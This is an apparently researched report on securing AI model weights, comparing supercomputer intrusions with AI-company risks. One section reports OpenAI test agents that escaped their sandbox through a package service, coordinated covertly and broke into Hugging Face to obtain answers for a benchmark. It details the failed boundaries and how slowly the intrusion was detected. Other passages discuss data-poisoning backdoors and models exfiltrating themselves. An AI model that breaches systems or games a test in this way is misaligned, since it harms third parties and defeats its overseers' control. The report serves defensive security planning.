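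After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The agency had already judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable more state and non-state actors to carry out intrusions.

Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, and the models still got through, so good credentials and segmentation are not enough without monitoring. They are still worth having because each boundary forces an intruder to take another step that a defender can notice. Defenders now have less time to notice those steps, so automatic responses, such as suspending an account before anyone has investigated, are more attractive than they were against human intruders.

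### A company's own model crossing boundaries

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the tasks and broke in to get them.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. In its later technical report, OpenAI says that the test included 198 tasks that no model had solved. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities.

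The agents were after a higher test score, which isn't among the motives that explain past cluster intrusions, but the result looked much like an ordinary attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process datasets, and got root on at least one server. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to controlling parts of several clusters.

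Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before either company knew whose agents were responsible. The disclosure reports that the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

#### Which boundaries failed

OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal service that fetched packages for them, and they got out through that service.

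| Boundary | How it failed |
|---|---|
| No direct internet access | The package service could reach outside networks, and the agents got out through it |
| Separate tasks for separate agents | The agents left messages for one another on the package service |
| Limited rights on the package service | Many jobs shared one login, which agents turned into administrator access in June |
| A sandbox around each agent | Two agents independently got root on the machine beneath |
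| Hugging Face's logins | Users had left working credentials in public, and the agents found 14 in one dataset |

Most of these failures would be familiar to people who run supercomputing centers. A shared login gave too many jobs the same access, and a service connected to two networks created a path between them, as the status page did at Fugaku. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, so installing patches promptly wouldn't have been enough.

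Agents also reached credentials in OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, in a separate test, a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left on the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Its agents then obtained tokens associated with OpenAI's cloud identity service and its secrets management service, which stores credentials for other systems. OpenAI says this played no part in the Hugging Face breach. It may be more worrying than that breach for the security of model weights, because a thief would look in a secrets management service for credentials for checkpoint storage.

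#### How long detection took

OpenAI's tools noticed the agents well before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service; an internal team sees signs of it around this time |
| 27 June | An alert reports scanning of the internal network; responders trace it to the test and advise that stopping is not required |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to find an administrator-level compromise and take the package service offline |
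| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cyber tests on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | A third alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach and begins containment |

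The third alert came eleven days after the agents regained internet access. In that time, an intruder limited to 10 megabits per second could have copied about 60 percent of a 2-terabyte model.

The June responders had the right evidence but also an innocent explanation for it, because a model taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like an intruder. Staff at an open HPC center who see someone scanning their internal network don't have that explanation, so in this respect an AI company has a harder time recognizing an attack.

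Hugging Face had trouble connecting its alerts too. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says the alerts' severity did not rise as it should have, so staff didn't see the full extent of the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face later used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, a figure from Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to noze, the safeguards on two Claude models hindered this work by treating the analysis of an exploit like an attack, and Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model on its own machines.

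OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and the team had already received two alerts. Under OpenAI's new response rule, which addresses the June mistake more directly, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

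OpenAI also found that models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often in the same test when they had the instructions and tools of the public ChatGPT product. This is reassuring for customers, but less so for research, where OpenAI deliberately tests models without many of those protections.

OpenAI concludes that segmentation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but that a company should not rely on any single control. OpenAI now puts two independent network barriers around risky tests. In October, CISA and the NSA led voluntary federal guidance on securing such test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

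The main change is that the intruder can be a model under test, which starts inside the cluster with credentials the company gave it. Open centers put their strongest boundary between the internet and the cluster, and such a model is already past it. An AI company therefore needs to separate its test environments from its weights at least as strictly as it separates the weights from the internet.

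## Which risks can the supercomputer record not show?

Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts of the July break-in, so outsiders can study it closely. But a quiet theft of model weights may never be reported, because the company may not know that anyone has copied them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment of AI risks that drew on more than 100 experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The known supercomputer intrusions don't include one either. This is too little evidence to conclude that such thefts are rare.

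### Has anyone stolen weights since?

The leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted are consistent with this finding. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers and Mistral had given its weights to a customer, so whoever posted the files didn't have to break in.

The closest case since then happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that someone used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a small number of them. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026)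 reports that an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and run a program on them.

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's updated notice, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. An intruder therefore did get access to weights, but they belonged to Fireworks' customers, and none of the accounts mentions a frontier AI company's model among them. Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it, so the intruders may not have been after the weights.

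The case also shows that a weight theft can take time to become public. Fireworks' first notice, on 9 October, mentioned only stolen secrets. The company disclosed the effect on models a month later, so anyone who counted weight thefts in late October would have missed this one.

As of early December 2026, no frontier AI company has publicly confirmed a theft of its own weights.

### Why silence is weak evidence

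Cryptocurrency mining uses electricity and slows other people's jobs, which can reveal the intrusion. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and working as well as before. The company finds out only if its monitoring catches the copying or if the copy turns up somewhere. That can happen when a thief posts the weights or offers them for sale, but not when an intelligence agency runs the model on its own machines.

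A company that discovers an intrusion may not disclose it. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so this was not a theft of model weights. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data. Governments may also keep thefts secret, because an agency that discovers one by spying on the thief would reveal its source by announcing it.

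A short calculation shows how little a quiet year should change anyone's mind. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone steals a company's weights in a given year, and 30 percent of such thefts become public by the end of it. A year without news lowers the estimate from 20 percent to 15 percent:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.15

If only 5 percent of thefts by states become public, the absence of public reports lowers the estimated chance that such a theft has happened from 20 percent to just 19. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence that criminals aren't selling frontier weights openly, but very poor evidence that intelligence agencies haven't stolen them.

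### How high could the theft rate be?

Statisticians can put an upper bound on the rate of an event that nobody has yet observed. Suppose that five companies have each had weights worth stealing for four years, or 20 company-years in total, with no thefts. If thefts happen independently and at a constant rate of *r* per company per year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−20*r*). That chance falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/20, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 0.15 thefts per company per year.

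If only a share *d* of thefts ever becomes known, the bound rises to

*r* = 3 / (20 × *d*)

If *d* is 30 percent, the bound is 0.5 thefts per company per year, or one every two years. The table also includes a lower disclosure rate and a shorter period, since many readers may doubt that the weights of 2023 are a good guide to today's.

| Share of thefts that become known | Upper bound from 20 company-years | Upper bound from 5 company-years |
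|---|---|---|
| All | 0.15 a year | 0.6 a year |
| 30 percent | 0.5 a year | 2 a year |
| 10 percent | 1.5 a year | 6 a year |

These figures are the highest theft rates consistent with the lack of reports, and the true rate could be zero. But an upper limit of two thefts per company per year is too high to rule out much.

The bound is probably less firm than it looks, because it assumes that thefts happen independently and at a constant rate. The rate is unlikely to be constant, because the models have become much more valuable. Thefts aren't independent, because companies share software and cloud providers, and a single government's decision could put all of them at risk in the same month.

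Adding more years from the supercomputer record would not help here, because most of those machines never held weights that anyone would want. A hundred centers watched for twenty years without a weight theft would lower the bound to 0.0015, but that figure would mostly describe sites without such weights.

### Attack routes missing from the record

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defines the attacker classes, lists the ways an attacker might get hold of a model. It describes 38 of them in nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The confirmed supercomputer intrusions fall mostly into three of those categories.

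| RAND's category | Examples | In the confirmed supercomputer cases |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Exploiting known or unknown software flaws | Common, mostly as a way to get root |
| Compromising existing credentials | Stolen, cracked or exposed passwords and keys | The most common way in |
| Undermining the access control system | Stealing secret material that the login system relies on | No clear case |
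| Bypassing the security system | Wrong settings, less secure copies | Fugaku |
| AI-specific attacks | Distillation, poisoned machine learning software | None |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Side channels, wiretaps, reaching airgapped networks | None |
| Unauthorized physical access | Planted devices, break-ins | None |
| Supply chain attacks | Compromised equipment, software or vendors | None |
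| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, planted employees | None |

An attack route may be missing from the supercomputer record because attackers used it without anyone noticing, in which case its absence gives an AI company no reassurance. Attackers may also not have needed the route, since they don't have to bribe an administrator when a researcher's stolen key works. That gives an AI company little reassurance, because its weights are worth far more effort than most academic data.

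#### Recruited insiders

An employee who decides to steal data already has a working login. The best-documented case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The pages described the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers but did not include model weights.

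According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted the text into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those. Google first questioned him about an upload in December 2023, about 19 months after he started. An egress limit would not have helped, because at 3 kilobytes a page, the text of 2,000 pages would take about five seconds to send at 10 megabits per second.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*). On 20 August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the trade secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After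 IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

The US government has continued to treat the case as involving more than Ding alone, and in October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*). Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

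A jury and a judge have both found that the theft happened, but no court ruling now supports the claim that Ding committed it for a state. Anyone compiling a list of state espionage cases in February would have included this one, then had to remove it in August. The judge's description is also rather worrying for defenders, because a trained thief might never be discovered if a feeble and disorganized one could go unquestioned for more than a year and a half.

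#### Hardware and suppliers

There is good evidence that states tamper with equipment on its way to the buyer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 included photographs of NSA staff opening packages of network hardware to install backdoors. No documented supercomputer case involves this kind of tampering, but few centers take their servers apart to check for it.

In 2024, the record nearly came to include a serious attack through a supplier. An engineer investigating half-second delays in SSH logins traced them to a backdoor in xz, a free compression library that many Linux systems load alongside SSH. The contributor who planted it, whose identity is unknown, had spent more than two years earning the trust of the library's maintainer. The engineer found the backdoor before it had reached most production systems. If the contributor had taken a little more time to hide the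 delay, the backdoor could have given them access to research centers and AI companies without stolen keys.

Thousands of identical accelerators make firmware attacks more attractive, because an attacker who hid a flaw in the firmware of a popular AI chip would have it on every cluster that uses the chip.

#### Physical access and side channels

Someone who can walk out with a drive could steal model weights without being slowed by network transfer limits. A solid-state drive smaller than a finger can hold two terabytes.

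Side channels are physical effects, such as power use, timing or radio emissions, that reveal what a computer is processing. Researchers have recovered the weights of small neural networks in the laboratory by measuring a small GPU's radio emissions. Doing the same to a frontier model spread over thousands of chips would be far harder, and there is no public evidence that anyone can. But an attacker who only measures these effects leaves no logins, files or network traffic. The investigations of 2004, 2020 and 2026 relied on logs and leftover files, so they could not have found any such attack.

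#### Secret changes to a model

An intruder may want to alter a model instead of copying it, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model sees a certain phrase. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number of documents needed hardly depended on the model's size.

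Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a backdoor that made a model quietly sabotage security code would probably be harder to plant. But 250 poisoned documents amount to perhaps a megabyte or two, and a limit on outgoing data would not stop them because they enter the company from outside.

Intruders at supercomputing centers have had enough access to alter research data. At Fugaku, the intruder altered scripts on several servers. Nobody has reported an intruder altering research results, but a slightly changed dataset would be much harder to spot than a stolen key, and centers have rarely had a reason to look for such changes. Hugging Face did check its public models for tampering after the July break-in.

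### What the SL5 Standard requires

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on the routes missing from the record. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published its first version, a preliminary draft, in March 2026. The task force is a nonprofit group that wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, chip providers and data center operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft thanks security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing but says this does not mean they endorse it.

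The draft is meant mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. The draft argues that, at that stage, a model's value comes more from work inside the company than from serving customers. This matters because the network it describes has no outside connection and so could not host a public chatbot.

#### Buildings

Everything with a network path to the protected models has to be in a "Red Zone", a space built to the standards US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are prohibited, as are windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber with two interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest clearance have to be present at all times.

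Inside the larger network, the systems that directly access the weights sit in separate "Weight Enclaves", each of which must fit in a single facility. Programmers may not write and run code there interactively, and only tested software with a valid signature may run. The racks need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. This is because spies could record emissions and because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying the emissions of its own hardware.

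Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to one another, and any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. This could be the most painful requirement in the document for companies that spread their computing over many providers.

#### Chips

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the main processor can usually read the data the accelerators are processing. The draft calls for accelerators that block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt what they send to one another, reject unsigned code, resist physical tampering, and prove to other machines that they are genuine. Even an intruder with root on the server would then be unable to read the weights.

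Encrypting the traffic between GPUs seemed hardly worthwhile against the likely intruder considered earlier, someone with root access to a node. It is more useful against a state that can tap the cables or take over the host, but only in combination with other protections.

Today's chips don't meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and that manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Chips also lack a defense against an attacker who combines permitted operations, each harmless alone, to leak the data.

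#### Staff

The draft sorts every job into five sensitivity levels. All candidates fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. The top two levels also require interviews with candidates and their references. Screening is repeated every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in the most sensitive jobs accept limits on what they may do after leaving. Two people must approve important operations on the weights.

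A company can't match a government's vetting, because it can use only the sources that private employers may lawfully consult. The draft lists as open questions whether this vetting is good enough, how to screen foreign staff, and how much monitoring states such as California allow. It also allows a company's own security chief to certify its buildings. The draft itself expresses doubts about this, which seem justified because the security chief would work for the company that wants to start using the building.

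#### Why these measures need years

Most defenses that the supercomputer record supports can be added to a running system. KIT built its two-factor login in six weeks. By contrast, a shielded hall has to be planned before construction starts, and a chip's security features have to be designed before the chip goes to the factory. A company that decides in 2028 that it needs such chips can buy only those designed years earlier. Vetting hundreds of people also takes time, and suppliers need notice before they can meet stricter contracts.

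The task force therefore wants companies to prepare now, so that they could switch to this level of protection within six months of deciding to. Task force members are already building mock data centers with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, an AI safety research program that lists one of the members as a mentor.

Reading too much into the supercomputer record is risky, because a company that planned only for stolen keys and bad settings would not be ready for the attacks that take longest to prepare for.

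Some of the preparation may not work even with enough notice. The draft requires companies to isolate outside data until it passes a check for poisoned content, but says that the best available checks are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The draft also treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider that might try to copy itself out, but leaves specific countermeasures to a later version.

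### Where do AI companies stand now?

No public audit rates any frontier AI company against RAND's security levels, so every estimate of a company's level relies on partial evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that security varies from company to company.

Current chips appear to lack features that SL5 needs, at least as the draft interprets it. If no accelerator on the market has them, no company that trains on such accelerators can be at SL5.

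Anthropic's statements suggest a level well below that. Its May 2025 protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. This puts them just short of SL3 on RAND's scale, because SL3 also covers insiders. Anthropic has since added controls, so this estimate may be out of date.

*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario published in April 2025, gives a lower figure. Its leading company, which is fictional but meant to resemble the real ones, starts at SL2, able to fend off an individual professional but not a determined criminal group.

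Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, evidently thinks the gap is too large for companies to close alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he proposes a national program to reach the top level. He has a stake in the framework he helped create, but the SL5 draft also concludes that companies may need the government's help, particularly with vetting.

The leading companies are probably between SL2 and SL3, with some parts of their defenses better than that. If so, a state that made one of them a priority would probably not need the most exotic methods on RAND's list.

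### Would a state use anything unusual?

That last point supports a serious objection to worrying about shielded rooms. Spies have budgets and deadlines, and logging in with a stolen password is cheap and deniable and reveals no secret technique. On this view, the supercomputer record is a good guide even to state attacks, because states start by exploiting the same weaknesses as other attackers.

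A well-documented theft from a chip company supports this. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that a hacking group linked to China had been inside the network of NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 to early 2020. The hackers got in through employees' accounts, with the help of login details leaked from other websites, and got around the second login factor by changing the phone numbers it used. They then returned every few weeks to look for new files, which they sent out through ordinary cloud storage services. Most of these methods would have been familiar to an administrator who had dealt with the supercomputer intrusions of 2004 or 2020.

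The Fireworks case also fits. The intruders there used misused credentials and a hosting provider, and still reached model weights.

The objection is right about where an attack is likely to start, but weaker on what happens after a company has fixed its ordinary weaknesses. Suppose an attempt with stolen credentials costs a state $100,000 and works one time in five, for an average of $500,000 per success. Recruiting an insider costs $2 million and works two times in five, or $5 million per success, so the state would choose credentials. If the company then improves its logins until only one credential attempt in a hundred works, that method costs $10 million per success and recruiting an insider becomes cheaper. These figures are invented, but many others would produce the same switch.

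The better a company applies the lessons of the supercomputer record, the less useful the record is for predicting the next attack. For a company at SL2, most of the money is still best spent on preventing stolen credentials and bad settings. The only exceptions are measures with long lead times, which the company has to order while problems that are cheaper to fix remain unsolved.

A state also considers the risk of detection, not only cost. Failed logins set off alarms, so an agency that wants to keep access to a company's next three models may spend much more on a route that nobody is watching.

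### Better records for the missing risks

For decades, defense contractors and chip companies have held files that states wanted. This makes them a closer match to AI companies than academic supercomputer centers are, both in what attackers want and why they want it, even if their hardware differs.

| Case | What it can tell an AI company |
|---|---|
| NXP, 2017–2020 | How long a state-linked group may stay, and how its victim finds out |
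| US military aircraft, 2008–2014 | How thieves choose files |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | How an attack spreads through a trusted supplier |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | How secret changes can stay hidden on an isolated network |

NXP's intruders stayed for more than two years, while the Fugaku intruder had about two days before a contractor noticed odd traffic. Someone planning defenses around the Fugaku figure would badly underestimate how long a patient thief could stay. NXP learned of the break-in only after the same group attacked a Dutch airline and investigators there noticed connections to NXP's network. A group that had attacked only NXP might have stayed longer.

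In the aircraft case, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation industry, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data from Boeing and other contractors. He told the hackers which people to target and which files were worth taking. A thief of model weights might want an adviser who knows which checkpoint to take. Companies could watch for outsiders who ask their staff unusually specific questions, as well as for unusual logins.

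In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update to network management software, and about 18,000 organizations installed it. The intruders followed up at only a small share of them, so the number of infected machines would be a poor guide to whom they were targeting. The intruders also went unnoticed for most of a year, although the victims included US government departments and security companies.

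Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. It is the clearest precedent for secretly changing a system that its owners believed to be isolated. Unlike damaged centrifuges, which operators eventually notice, a subtly altered model might go undetected.

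These records include only the operations that somebody discovered, and the lack of reports about weights has the same flaw. They are still more useful than the supercomputer cases for estimating how long a state keeps its access, whom it recruits and how its victims find out. The fullest version is probably classified, so an AI company could learn from it only if intelligence agencies agreed to share what they know. The SL5 draft suggests such sharing as one way to vet staff.
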